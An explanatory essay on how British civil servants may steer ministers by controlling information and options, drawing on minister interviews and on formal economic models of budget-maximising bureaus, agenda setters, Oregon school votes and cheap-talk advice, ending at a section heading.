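# How officials steer ministers by controlling what they know and choose from

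## What ministers decide and what officials prepare for them

In British government, ministers take decisions and civil servants prepare them. Ministers are politicians who hold office for as long as the prime minister and the voters allow, while civil servants stay in post when governments change. A minister choosing between policies depends on civil servants for most of the facts, cost estimates and forecasts, and usually for the list of policies to choose from. Political scientists, economists and ministers have long asked whether civil servants use that position to get the decisions they prefer, how they do it, and how often it works.

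Only a small part of the civil service deals with ministers. Yong (2026), in *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, puts the whole service at about 450,000 staff and says that contact with ministers falls largely to the 7,500 or so in its senior grades and some of those just below them. *When trust is lost* (2026), a discussion paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, gives a wider count, in which around 35,000 policy officials deal with some 250 ministers and special advisers (the temporary political appointees whom ministers bring with them). That is about 140 officials for each minister or adviser.

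### One decision, from request to record

Suppose an environment secretary wants less fertiliser to wash off farmland into rivers. The request may begin as a remark in a meeting or a note scribbled on an earlier paper. The private office, the small team of officials who run the minister's diary and paperwork, passes it to the policy team that covers the subject. Such requests are often vague. *Ministers reflect on the civil service* (McAlary and Bryer, 2026) draws on the Institute's interviews with nearly 200 former ministers. One of them, Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018 to 2021, warned that officials may interpret a passing comment and come back with something four weeks later. Officials raise other subjects themselves, because a law is about to expire or a court has ruled against the department.

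Someone in the policy team then drafts a submission, the paper in which British officials give a minister facts, options and a recommendation. *Submissions of authority*, by the former official Greenway (2017), describes the typical submission as a highly structured three-page note with annexes. For the rivers decision, the options might be a ban on spreading fertiliser near water, payments to farmers who leave the banks unplanted, and more inspectors. The submission might recommend the payments.

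The draft next goes round the department for clearance. Finance, the press office, economists, statisticians and scientists may all have to agree to it, and so may the permanent secretary, the department's most senior career official. Greenway thinks the submission serves the permanent secretary as well as the minister, because it makes the department agree on a position as well as framing the minister's decision. So the minister tends to read what is left after officials have settled their differences. If the policy affects other departments, their ministers must agree too, often by letter. The Cabinet Office's *Ministers rip up consultation culture*, a press release of March 2026, calls these exchanges "onerous" and says that ministers will consider plans to streamline them.

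Special advisers usually see the paper before the minister does. In some departments, no paper reaches the minister until an adviser has approved it, according to the Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser*, a guide for people new to the job. The private office sorts the papers into those that need an answer at once, those that relate to long-term priorities and those already overdue. It may send minor ones to a junior minister, an adviser or an official instead. The rest go into the red box, the case of papers that a minister works through in the evening. One former special adviser described 30 to 50 submissions a day to the Institute. Another, who had worked in the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, described handling about 80 decisions a night by "pattern matching", which meant finding a similar paper from three months earlier and assuming that the minister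 would give the same answer.

The minister accepts the recommendation, picks another option, asks for more work or refuses. The private office tells the policy team the decision, and the submission stays on file as the formal record of it. Michael Fallon, defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, recalled overruling officials by telling them that he knew they recommended A, and then B, but he was doing C. He said "they would go off and do it". Fallon could choose C because he knew it existed and had some idea of what it would involve.

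### Who decides, and what officials owe them

Under the constitution, ministers make decisions and answer to Parliament for what their departments do, while officials advise them and carry out their decisions. The government restated ministers' accountability in 2018, when a spokesperson quoted in The Independent's *Former ministers should be held accountable if policies go wrong* called it "deeply rooted in our constitution" and pointed to the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct for ministers. Yong argues that this doctrine of ministerial responsibility also makes supporting the government in office the primary duty of officials. The Armstrong Memorandum, an official statement of 1985 quoted in Towler's *Call Time*, even held that the civil service has "no constitutional personality or responsibility separate from the duly constituted Government of the day". Yong is not persuaded by those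 who hold that officials owe a higher duty to the Crown or the state.

In *The case for a non-political British civil service*, Bogdanor compares the official to a barrister, who asks how best to present the case, not whether the client is guilty. He cites Robin Butler, later cabinet secretary, who in the 1970s worked 14 hours a day on Edward Heath's economic policies and then, after the election of February 1974, worked the same hours on Harold Wilson's opposing policies.

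The duties most relevant to advice are in the Civil Service Code, which has had a statutory basis since the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. The Code's four values are integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Honesty means that officials must not deceive or knowingly mislead ministers. Objectivity means that they must base advice on the evidence, present options and facts accurately, and not ignore inconvenient facts. The cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, plans to update the Code in the spring of 2027, according to UA.News' *Antonia Romeo announces changes to UK civil service performance assessment*. Officials will probably still be free to tell a minister forcefully that they disagree, but they will have to carry out the minister's decision and must not arrange the facts to prevent a decision they think is wrong.

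### Weber's amateur and expert

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic reasons why the right to decide may give less power than it appears to. In *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, he argued that a politician in charge of a department is an amateur facing trained experts, and that the same is just as true of kings and parliaments. He also argued that officials add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret, well beyond what their work requires.

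The second claim matters more for control. A minister can check an expert by hiring another one, if both can see the same material. Weber saw this, and distinguished technical training, which outsiders can also have, from the knowledge officials gain from the files and from running things. An outside agronomist may know more about fertiliser than anyone in the department, but will not know how many farmers dropped out of the last payment scheme unless an official tells them.

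The British evidence on the first claim is mixed. Patrick McLoughlin, transport secretary from 2012 to 2016, told new ministers, much as Weber would have, that the experts in the department are the civil servants, not the minister. But officials now change jobs so often that the roles sometimes reverse. McAlary and Bryer report that David Lidington, justice secretary in 2017 and 2018, found that a long-serving minister could end up supplying the department's institutional memory. The Institute for Government's discussion paper finds that parts of the service lack expertise and that advice has got worse over time. But Gregory Baker, an energy minister from 2010 to 2014, found that most of his officials knew their subjects in depth even when they were new to them. Turnover reduces officials' expertise, but it doesn't make the minister any better informed. Even the newest member of the rivers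 team has the files, the analysts and contacts in the farming lobby, and so has an information advantage, meaning knowledge of costs, facts or consequences that the minister lacks.

### What counts as steering

Steering means shaping what a decision-maker is told or offered so that they choose what the adviser prefers, when they would have chosen differently had they known what the adviser knew. Having more information than the decision-maker is not in itself an abuse. The definition applies whatever the adviser wants, whether that is a bigger budget, as the economist William Niskanen assumed, a different policy, or a quiet life. The outcome need not be bad, because officials can also steer a minister away from a foolish policy. Bogdanor remarks that many of the policies blocked by Sir Humphrey, the permanent secretary in the television comedy *Yes Minister*, were quite foolish.

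Honest persuasion, honest error and selection are ordinary parts of an official's work, but they can look like steering from outside. If the rivers team argues hard for payments, sets out the case against them fairly and wins, the minister has chosen with the same knowledge as the team and would choose the same again. If the team believes a forecast that is wrong, telling the minister everything it knew would not have changed the decision. Officials also have to leave out nearly everything they learn, because they spend weeks or months on a subject and have three pages to report it in. Leaving something out becomes steering when it would have changed the minister's mind and the official left it out for that reason.

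Steering is hardest to judge when nobody planned it. The Institute for Government's interviewees described a "departmental view" in some policy areas, a settled set of technical beliefs that officials hold whoever the minister is. An official who has absorbed such a view may leave out an option because it seems silly, without noticing that this is a choice. This limits the minister's options as much as leaving it out deliberately would. The Institute found that few people in government think officials are out to obstruct ministers, but many more see a strong bias towards the status quo. If they are right, much of what ministers experience as steering is unplanned.

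Steering is also different from foot-dragging. Baroness Fairhead, a trade minister from 2017 to 2019, remembered officials who said "Yes, yes, we'll do that" and then did not. That defeats a decision after the minister has taken it, whereas steering gets at the decision beforehand. The main channels are these, with the rivers case as the example except where a real one serves better:

- Withholding. The team knows that a trial of payments barely reduced the run-off, and does not mention the trial.
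- Framing, which means presenting the same facts in different ways or stressing some over others. The paper warns that a ban would close 200 farms, and does not add that this is one farm in a hundred.
- Choosing the options. George Eustice, environment secretary in 2020, warned against the submission with "three options, two of which don't make any sense at all" and a third that officials want. The two senseless ones are decoy options, there because the minister will reject them.
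- Timing and volume. The paper arrives the night before the minister must announce something, or the awkward finding sits in the sixth annex of the fortieth paper in the box.
- Settling matters between departments first. Environment and Treasury officials agree that there is no money for inspectors before either minister has heard the question, and a minister who wants to reopen it must now pick a fight with a colleague.
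- Writing the minutes. The minister says she would like a ban if the cost comes down, and the note of the meeting records that she was content to explore payments.

Choosing the options and settling things in advance are both forms of agenda control, the power to determine which questions and options reach the decision-maker. A minister can resist this to some extent, because anyone can see that a list has only one sensible option and ask for a longer one. Withholding information is harder to resist, because a minister who has never heard of the trial has no reason to ask about it.

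Ministers can use the same channels to control what other ministers know. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked his attorney-general to withhold from Cabinet information about the legality of suspending Parliament. Yong recounts that an official defended the request as "questionable but not unconstitutional", arguing that Johnson was only briefing Cabinet, not asking it for a decision. The official was helping one politician withhold information from others, which fits the duty to support the prime minister better than the duty to be open with ministers as a body.

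### What is wrong with the submissions system

Most of these channels run through the submission. The Institute for Government's *How to improve the ministerial submissions system*, published in November 2026, calls the system "outdated and dysfunctional" and says it "needs a shake-up".

Greenway had set out detailed complaints nine years earlier. He argued that many decisions involve great uncertainty and hundreds of possible combinations, but the standard format reduces them to a few options with risks attached, which he called guessing. He also argued that the system rewards officials who write well over those who get things done. His third complaint, the most relevant to steering, was about delay. He had seen submissions circulate in a department for months while officials fought over the wording and the minister did not know the work was happening. When the paper finally arrived, officials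 needed an answer at once, and the minister could accept a delay or be "bounced into the pre-cooked recommendation". Slow clearance can put a minister in this position even if no official intends it, and it gives good cover to an official who does.

Information also gets lost without anyone hiding it. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, polled government risk specialists for a report of November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Watchdog Urges Government to Embed Risk Management into Decision Making* reports that 58% of them said colleagues typically brought them in too late to shape decisions. Some officials do not dare to pass on bad news. Jeremy Hunt, a former chancellor, had trouble with civil servants who lacked the confidence to tell him that an idea of his was "barmy", and the Institute for Government describes self-censorship as a learned habit.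 Bogdanor blames disasters such as the HS2 railway and the Millennium Dome on officials who are so anxious for their minister to succeed that they warn too softly.

Most of the proposed remedies try to show ministers more of the work behind the advice they receive. Greenway's favourite example was the 2050 Calculator, a model built by the energy department in the early 2010s, which let ministers choose among more than 20,000 combinations of ways to supply and use energy. Officials no longer control the list of options, but they still choose the model's assumptions, and Greenway wanted those opened to outside experts and the public as well. The Institute's guide relies on special advisers, who should meet the policy team early, ask what is missing, widen the range of options, consult outsiders and hold back papers that are not ready. It also advises them not to try to be experts on everything,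 which is sensible because they may have 50 submissions to read before the evening, though that workload also limits how much they can check.

### Why steering is hard to see

To show that an official steered a minister, one has to know what the official knew and wanted, and what the minister would have done with the same knowledge. The file seldom contains evidence of any of these. A signed submission can result from either successful steering or good advice. The ministers who complain are the ones who noticed steering, or think they did, and the Institute for Government acknowledges that it gathered its interviewees' perceptions without checking them by observation. An earlier report by the Institute, quoted in the blog post *New rules* (2018), found that the conventions around ministers and officials "promote a tradition of secrecy" about who is responsible for what. Researchers therefore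 draw on several kinds of source. Economists have built formal models of what a self-interested adviser would do. Ministers have kept diaries, and the writers of a famous satire talked to people who had been present. Archives and public inquiries sometimes reveal papers that a minister never saw. Other sources include surveys of ministers and officials, experiments that vary what politicians or officials read, and the record of governments that gave ministers advisers of their own.

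## Formal models of officials who control budgets and choices

An economist builds a formal model by specifying what each party wants, what it knows and which moves it can make, then working out what it would do if it pursued its aims consistently. The model can show which of officials' advantages would matter if they behaved this way and which would disappear once a minister responded, but it cannot prove that real officials do behave this way. Most models of officials' power come from the United States and usually treat a legislature or the voters of a school district as the decision-maker, so they need some adapting before they apply to a minister.

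### Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, observed that economists had no theory of what officials try to maximise, and proposed that they maximise their bureau's total budget. He listed what an official might want, including salary, perks, reputation, power, patronage and a bureau that is easy to run, and argued that all of these grow with the budget. He expanded the paper into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), which became the standard economic account of why governments grow.

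The model has a bureau that supplies a service and a sponsor that pays for it. The bureau offers a whole year's output for a whole year's budget, rather than selling by the unit as a shop does, and the sponsor can only accept or refuse. Both know what each level of output is worth to the sponsor, but only the bureau knows its own costs.

Suppose an environment department pays an agency to inspect farms, and let Q be the number of inspectors. In thousands of pounds, Q inspectors are worth 200Q − Q² to the department, so the first is worth 199 and each further one adds a little less. They cost 40Q + Q², so the first costs 41 and each further one costs a little more, because good recruits become harder to find.

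1. If the department knew the costs and could pick any number, it would maximise the difference between value and cost, 160Q − 2Q². That difference is greatest at 40 inspectors, who are worth 6,400 and cost 3,200. The department keeps a surplus of 3,200.
2. The agency wants the largest budget instead. The most the department would ever pay is 10,000, for 100 inspectors.
3. But 100 inspectors would cost 14,000, and the agency has to deliver what it promises. It therefore looks for the largest number whose value to the department still covers the cost. Setting 200Q − Q² equal to 40Q + Q² gives 80.
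4. The agency offers 80 inspectors for 9,600, or none. They are worth exactly 9,600 to the department, which gains nothing by accepting and loses nothing either. A real agency would shave a little off the price to settle the matter.

The department ends up with twice as many inspectors as it should have, at three times the cost. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because 80 inspectors do cost 9,600. The waste is in the last few inspectors, who cost nearly 200 each and are worth about 40.

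If costs were lower, at a flat 40 per inspector, the best number of inspectors would be 80, but the agency would ask for 100. It would receive 10,000, spend 4,000 on inspectors and have 6,000 left to spend as it liked. An auditor could in principle find that money, but Niskanen warned that an analyst should expect no help from the agency, which has no reason to reveal its lowest possible costs or even to find out what they are.

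It is less clear why the department accepts. The agency might simply refuse to quote for any other number, which is the crudest form of agenda control. *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, by the economist David Friedman, describes the model differently, with the bureau exaggerating the cost of every smaller output until none seems worth having. The agency would tell the department that 40 inspectors cost 6,500, which is 100 more than they are worth, so the department would be free to ask for 40 but would not want to. Only the lie counts as steering, because a department facing an ultimatum would have no better choice than 80 even if it knew the true costs. To get its 40 inspectors, the department needs to know what they cost and be able to ask for them.

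### When refusal doesn't mean going without

In Niskanen's model, the sponsor gets nothing if it refuses the bureau's offer. That is rare in government, where a minister who rejects a submission usually keeps the existing policy and last year's budget. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, centred their model on what happens after a rejection. A proposer, called the setter, puts a single budget to a vote and wants the highest one that will pass. If a majority rejects it, spending goes to a level that the law has already fixed, called the reversion point.

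Suppose a single decider's ideal budget is 50, and she dislikes spending too much as much as spending too little. If the budget reverts to 20 when she refuses a proposal, she will accept anything up to 80, which is as far above her ideal as 20 is below it, so the setter proposes 80. If it reverts to 45, she will accept no more than 55. At a reversion point of 50 or more, she will reject any increase, and the budget stays where it is.

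The decider in this model knows her own preferences, the proposal and the consequence of refusing it, yet she still ends up with 80 when she wanted 50. An official can therefore have power over a decision without knowing more than the decider, provided that only the official can make proposals and the outcome of refusing is bad enough for the decider.

Romer and Rosenthal imagine a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one. Yet the more decrepit the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve, and if the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve one that every voter thinks is too big. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have made federal programmes justify their whole budget from nothing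 every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut spending, but if Congress can't imagine letting a programme lapse, a reversion point of zero gives the agency a stronger threat. Romer and Rosenthal thought a higher reversion point would control spending better.

Unlike these voters, a minister can usually send the paper back and ask for something else. That takes time, which is why the late submissions that Greenway complained of matter so much. If she must announce something tomorrow and refuses today's paper, she will have nothing to announce, so the delay has moved her reversion point from the existing policy to a public embarrassment. In Romer and Rosenthal's model the law fixes the reversion point, but officials can sometimes move it, and they can also influence what the minister thinks will happen if she refuses.

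In the model, a proposer has no reason to offer a second option, because the decider would only use it to get closer to her own ideal. In practice, submissions normally contain several options. Some officials include them to fulfil their duty under the Civil Service Code, and others may be adding decoys, which the model does not account for.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was an unusually good place for the two economists to test the idea. School districts there had to win a local vote for any budget above a set amount, the reversion point. The state constitution derived that amount from a tax base going back to 1916, which grew by 6% a year. By the 1970s, the size of a district's reversion point was an accident of history. Some districts could run their schools for the year without a vote, while others would have had little or nothing if the vote failed. If the model is right, districts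 with low reversion points should have passed larger budgets than similar districts with high ones, whereas the reversion point should make no difference if voters get the budget the middle voter wants.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, examined 111 districts that held budget votes for the 1971–72 school year. They allowed for family income, the cost of an extra dollar of school spending to a typical household, and the number of pupils per family. They estimated that a district needed about $211 a pupil to keep its schools open. Districts whose reversion point was just below that threshold proposed budgets about 14% higher than those just above it. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 25%.

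The threat was real, too. In some districts a failed vote had closed the schools for several months.

The simple model did less well above the threshold. It predicts that budgets fall as the reversion point rises, but the estimates showed them rising slightly. Ladha and colleagues could account for this, because a setter who is unsure how many people will vote may behave differently from one who knows. But a theory that is consistent with both a rise and a fall gains little support from either result. The Oregon data support the narrower claim that voters gave way when the alternative was closed schools.

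The same study found a second source of power that the original model had left out. The state gave districts an average of $229 a pupil in aid, and voters seemed not to know about it. On a scale from 0 (voters counted all the aid) to 1 (they ignored it), the estimate was 0.975. An extra dollar from the state led to an extra dollar of spending and no reduction in local taxes. The unnoticed aid raised proposed budgets by roughly 30%, about twice the effect of the threshold. Voters' failure to notice it also made the threat more convincing, since almost every district would have been above $211 if voters had counted the aid.

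Ladha and colleagues inferred this ignorance from spending patterns and did not ask voters what they knew. Their estimate also does not show that superintendents hid the aid, although superintendents benefited if nobody mentioned it. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found contrary evidence in later Oregon votes, held between 1981 and 1986, where large districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar. But they agreed about the reversion point, finding that large districts used low reversion points to extract more spending than voters wanted.

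The superintendents also lacked the perfect information that the theory assumes. A setter who knew exactly what voters would accept would narrowly win every vote at the first attempt, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote, and four of those needed four attempts. The estimates suggest that voters' limits were hard to judge, since asking for $50 a pupil too much would cut the expected vote in favour from 53.5% to 44.6%. Superintendents who lost didn't learn much from the result either. Sixteen of the 42 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. This may have been sensible, since in some districts fewer people voted no at the second attempt even though turnout rose, perhaps because closed schools had begun to look like a real possibility.

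The best evidence comes from a change in Oregon's rule. Between 1987 and 1990 a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in dollars if a vote failed. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal) compared budgets before and after the change and found that the new rule sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threat. A comparison over time is more convincing than one between districts with high and low reversion points in a single year, which may differ in unmeasured ways.

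The setter model doesn't fit all school districts. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 districts in New York State in 1975–76 and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones came closer to what the middle voter wanted. Perhaps a superintendent finds it harder to bluff voters he knows personally. Voters in a large district can't summon the superintendent, ask for a cheaper proposal or replace him, whereas a minister can do at least the first two with her officials. But a minister may have 50 submissions to consider in a day, while those voters had one budget.

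### Sponsors who answer back

In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe (1983) accepted Niskanen's budget-maximising officials for the sake of argument but criticised his account of the sponsor, the legislature that funds the bureau. They thought it irrational for the sponsor to tell the bureau the most it would pay for each level of output and then let the bureau choose, since in real budgeting the legislature makes the final decision. Niskanen's book explains this behaviour by arguing that legislators who want a lot of some service join the committee that oversees it, and the committee then presents the full legislature with a take-it-or-leave-it budget. Miller and Moe replied that in that case the power belongs to the committee, and the legislature is responsible for the result. They also pointed out that the appropriations committees of Congress had a reputation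 for frugality.

In their own version, the sponsor pays a price per unit and decides how many units to buy. They had seen Congress buy aircraft this way. When it considered the Harrier jet, priced at $4.6 million each, the committee seemed able to order as many or as few as it liked. The outcome then depends on which side reveals its position first.

If the farm inspectors' department goes first, it tells the agency how many inspectors it would hire at each price. The agency picks the price that brings in the most money, 100 per inspector, and the department hires 50. The agency gets 5,000, spends 4,500 on inspectors and keeps 500. The agency's officials still get their way, because they choose the price knowing how the department will respond. But the department now keeps a surplus of 2,500, whereas the all-or-nothing offer left it with none.

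If the department does not reveal what it is willing to pay and asks for a schedule of how many inspectors the agency could supply at each price, the agency does best by telling the truth. At any price, it gets the biggest budget by promising as many inspectors as it can supply. The schedule therefore reveals the agency's true average cost. The department uses it to order 40 inspectors at 80 each and keeps the whole surplus of 3,200. The officials' goals and knowledge of their costs have not changed, but they no longer know what the department is willing to pay.

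This is encouraging for ministers, but hiding demand is difficult. The agency can infer a good deal about what the department will pay from last year's budget, and a minister who has promised clean rivers in a manifesto has already revealed much of her demand. Miller and Moe call their ideal conditions unrealistic, though in their view no more so than economists' usual assumptions about perfect competition. It still helps a minister to ask what several different amounts would buy before saying how much she has in mind, because officials then have less information with which to tailor their proposals.

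Those who took Niskanen's model as a case against bureaus often wanted private contractors instead. Niskanen favoured them too, along with more competition. In his numerical example, a competitive industry supplied 100 units, a bureau 167 and a private monopoly 50. The monopoly produced about three-quarters of the total benefit of competition, and the bureau only about 55%. Miller and Moe, using their own rules, usually found the opposite ranking. In the worked example, a contractor who wanted profit would supply only about 27 inspectors, whichever side went first, and the department would usually do better with the bureau.

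Other economists treated the bureau and its sponsor as equals who bargain, since the bureau has only one customer and that customer has only one supplier. Casas-Pardo and Puchades-Navarro (2001), in *A Critical Comment on Niskanen's Model*, conclude that such bargaining never produces too much output, and that any excess comes from the way politicians make decisions. They also note that sponsors who tighten control usually want the same output at lower cost. But the conclusion about bargaining depends partly on what officials want. If the inspection agency cared only about its budget, and the department insisted on keeping half of the 3,200, the two could still agree on as many as 68 inspectors.

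A sponsor can also check what a bureau tells it. Gill's survey, *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction*, describes a model by Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen (1985) in which the bureau decides how much to lie and the legislature decides how closely to look. A bigger lie may bring a bigger budget, but the legislature is more likely to discover it, and officials suffer if it does. Bureaus in this model don't always exaggerate their costs, because quoting a high price is a mistake when a low one would lead the legislature to order much more. Some cautious officials in the model deceive more when they are less sure of the consequences.

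Competition between bureaus should also help. Niskanen complained that reformers' passion for merging bureaus with similar work seemed "diabolically designed" to reduce competition. According to Gill's survey, Conybeare argued in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that a bureau is less able to overcharge when another can offer the same service. In a 1981 model by Mackay and Weaver, also covered in the survey, two agencies offering substitutes always gain from merging and often gain from colluding. Two British departments can get some of the same benefit by settling a question between themselves before either minister hears of it.

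Gill makes a distinction that applies to all of these models. An official may control the agenda through authority, because nobody else may make a proposal, or through information, because nobody else knows what the alternatives would cost. Oregon's school superintendents had both kinds of control. A British official has very little control through authority, since a minister may ask for any option she likes, but a great deal through information.

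### What officials want

The assumption that officials want the largest possible budget has fared worst, and Niskanen was among the first to change it. In *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, Niskanen (1975) assumed instead that they pursue the discretionary budget, which Wikisum's *Niskanen*, a set of graduate students' notes, defines as the gap between what the legislature grants and what the output costs to produce. Officials can spend that gap on extra staff, comfortable offices or projects of their own. The article also let legislators monitor officials at a cost, so they stop when the next check would cost more than it is likely to save, much as a minister does when deciding how closely to read officials' papers.

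Friedman reached the same idea independently and illustrated it with two officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. Anyone would rather be Bernie, who has $1 million but can spend all of it as he chooses.

Suppose the agency can again make a single all-or-nothing offer, but now wants the widest gap between budget and cost. The gap is widest at 40 inspectors, the number the department should have. The agency asks for 6,400, spends 3,200 and keeps the other 3,200. The department still gains nothing from the inspectors. The table compares this case with the earlier ones.

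| What the agency wants, and how the department buys | Inspectors | Budget | Cost | Department's surplus | Left over for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department knows the costs and chooses freely | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Largest budget; one all-or-nothing offer | 80 | 9,600 | 9,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest budget; department reveals its demand and pays per inspector | 50 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 2,500 | 500 |
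| Largest budget; department hides its demand and asks for a schedule | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Widest gap between budget and cost; one all-or-nothing offer | 40 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 0 | 3,200 |

An agency that can make the department an all-or-nothing offer takes the department's whole surplus, whatever the agency's officials want. Their preferences only determine whether the surplus is spent on unnecessary inspectors or on the agency itself. If the agency wants to keep the gap between its budget and its costs but has to sell its services by the unit, it acts like a private contractor and supplies about 27 inspectors. This is too few, so a self-interested bureau can make government too small as well as too large.

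Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, went further in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). He first asked which parts of a budget benefit the officials in charge of it. A department's running costs pay for its staff and offices, but much of the rest goes straight to benefit claimants, contractors or other public bodies. A senior official gains nothing personally when pensions go up. Even a rise in running costs mostly helps junior staff, who get new posts and promotions but have the least influence over the budget. Senior officials would have to argue for the increase but would gain very little from it.

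Dunleavy thought that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budgets. They want to work on policy in small, congenial offices close to ministers, and would happily give up routine management. They therefore try to reshape their departments by passing the dull work to separate agencies, local authorities or contractors, which he called bureau-shaping. This helps to explain why Britain's top officials resisted so little in the late 1980s when the Thatcher government moved much of the civil service's day-to-day work into separate agencies, a change that budget-maximisers should have fought hard.

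Bureau-shapers have their own reasons to steer ministers. They might prefer an ingenious payment scheme for farmers, which a contractor can run, to a force of inspectors that the department must manage, and they might describe the two options in a way that favours the scheme. The theory is harder to test than Niskanen's because budgets are easier to measure than interesting work.

Larger budgets bring officials little extra pay, so the evidence is weak for the most obvious reason officials might want them. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion 1991) brings together two decades of research on Niskanen's theory, including a chapter by Robert Young on budget size and careers. Officials could still want larger budgets for reputation or out of conviction, but those motives vary more from person to person than the wish for a higher salary.

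Tests of the model's other predictions have also failed to support it. McGuire (1981), in *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies*, described his paper as the first direct test. The model predicts that when a service becomes cheaper to produce, a bureau held back only by its costs will expand so much that its total budget rises. Demand for public services should therefore look very sensitive to cost. McGuire compared this and a related prediction about public employment with other researchers' published estimates, and neither fitted. The test is indirect, since those researchers had been measuring something else, but it covers much more of government than school budgets do.

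The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), an assessment of Niskanen's work on a political science blog, calls the overall record mixed. One difficulty is that any test must also assume how closely the sponsor supervises the bureau, because a small budget may mean either that officials didn't want a large one or that somebody stopped them. By 1991 Niskanen accepted that some officials are zealots for the service they provide, and said he had been a zealot for efficiency when he worked in government. Niskanen (1996) called the book's general framework clearly incomplete.

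### Power without budget maximisation

The theory of officials' power doesn't depend on the theory of their motives. Suppose a minister and her officials disagree about how strictly to regulate fertiliser, on a scale from 0 to 100. The minister wants 70 and the officials, who worry about farmers, want 50. If the current rules are about to lapse and leave regulation at 20, the officials can offer her 50 and she will accept it. If the current rules stand at 60 and will continue, she will accept nothing weaker. The officials here want less government than the minister does, and the reversion point still determines whether they get it.

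Oregon's results support that part of the theory best, and they depend on a motive that was probably present there. As Romer and Rosenthal remark, a school superintendent may sincerely believe that the community needs more schooling. A superintendent who believes this will push for a bigger budget, but an official in a finance ministry may push just as hard for a smaller one. The claim that officials always want bigger budgets therefore fails, and so does the prediction that depends on it, that government always grows too large. Officials can still use an information advantage and agenda control to get what they want, though a decision-maker who can ask for other options, compare suppliers or keep her intentions private will give up less.

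A minister who knows what her officials want can also defend herself by discounting their advice, which all of these models leave out. If the environment team always warns that a ban would ruin farmers, she will start to take the warning less seriously, and the team will realise this. Models of biased advice start by assuming that the minister is suspicious in this way.

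## Formal models of biased advice and of when to delegate

Officials lose too when a minister learns to discount their warnings, because she won't believe them when farmers really do face ruin. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that when a decision-maker knows which way her adviser leans and can't check what he tells her, he can convey only a range in which the truth lies. Economists call such advice cheap talk, because the adviser faces no penalty for saying one thing rather than another. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

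### What a suspicious minister can learn

Suppose officials know how much per hectare it would take to persuade farmers to leave riverbanks unplanted. The minister knows only that the figure is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £1,000, a range written here as 0 to 1. She wants to pay exactly that figure, and her loss is the square of her error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The officials judge errors in the same way, but their ideal payment is always 0.1 (£100) above the true figure. The minister knows the size of this bias.

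The officials can't credibly report the exact figure. If the minister believed them, they would add 0.1 to it, so she would learn to subtract 0.1, and they would then add 0.2. They can, however, credibly make a rougher statement. A game theory lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare derives such a statement for this standard case.

The officials say only whether the figure is below or above 0.3. If the minister hears "below", her best guess is the middle of that range, so she pays 0.15. If she hears "above", she pays 0.65. When the true figure is exactly 0.3, the officials want 0.4, which is halfway between the two payments, so they don't mind which she makes. They prefer 0.15 when the figure is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so they have no reason to lie. A cutoff of 0.5 would not work, because the payments would be 0.25 and 0.75. Officials who knew the figure was 0.45 would want 0.55,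 which is closer to 0.75, so they would falsely say "above".

For a bias of b, the cutoff is 1/2 − 2b. It falls as the bias grows because the upper range must be wide enough that exaggerating would overshoot even what the officials want.

With no advice, the minister would pay 0.5 and her expected loss would be 1/12, or 0.083. A range of width w adds w³/12 to her expected loss, so the two ranges add 0.002 and 0.029, or 0.031 in all. This is much less than her loss with no advice, but still well above the zero she would have with full information.

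Officials with a smaller bias can convey more. Below a bias of 1/12, they can divide the scale into three ranges, each wider than the one below it by four times the bias. If the bias is 0.05, the cutoffs are at about 0.13 and 0.47. At a bias of 1/4 or more, they can convey nothing. Even when advice is possible, the minister may ignore it, in which case officials have no reason to say anything meaningful. This is consistent with the theory, but both sides do best with the largest number of ranges the bias allows.

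The officials gain nothing from their bias here. The minister pays 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as if she knew everything. The officials' expected loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.010 if they could bind themselves to tell the truth and she believed them. An adviser whose bias is known can't shift decisions in his favour on average, and the damage comes from the information he can no longer pass on.

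A minister's own sources may not protect her from biased advice. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) gives the decision-maker an imperfect private signal and finds that it can make the adviser's statements less informative. A likely reason is that the adviser can exaggerate more safely when the minister's own information will stop her from going too far.

### Letting the officials decide

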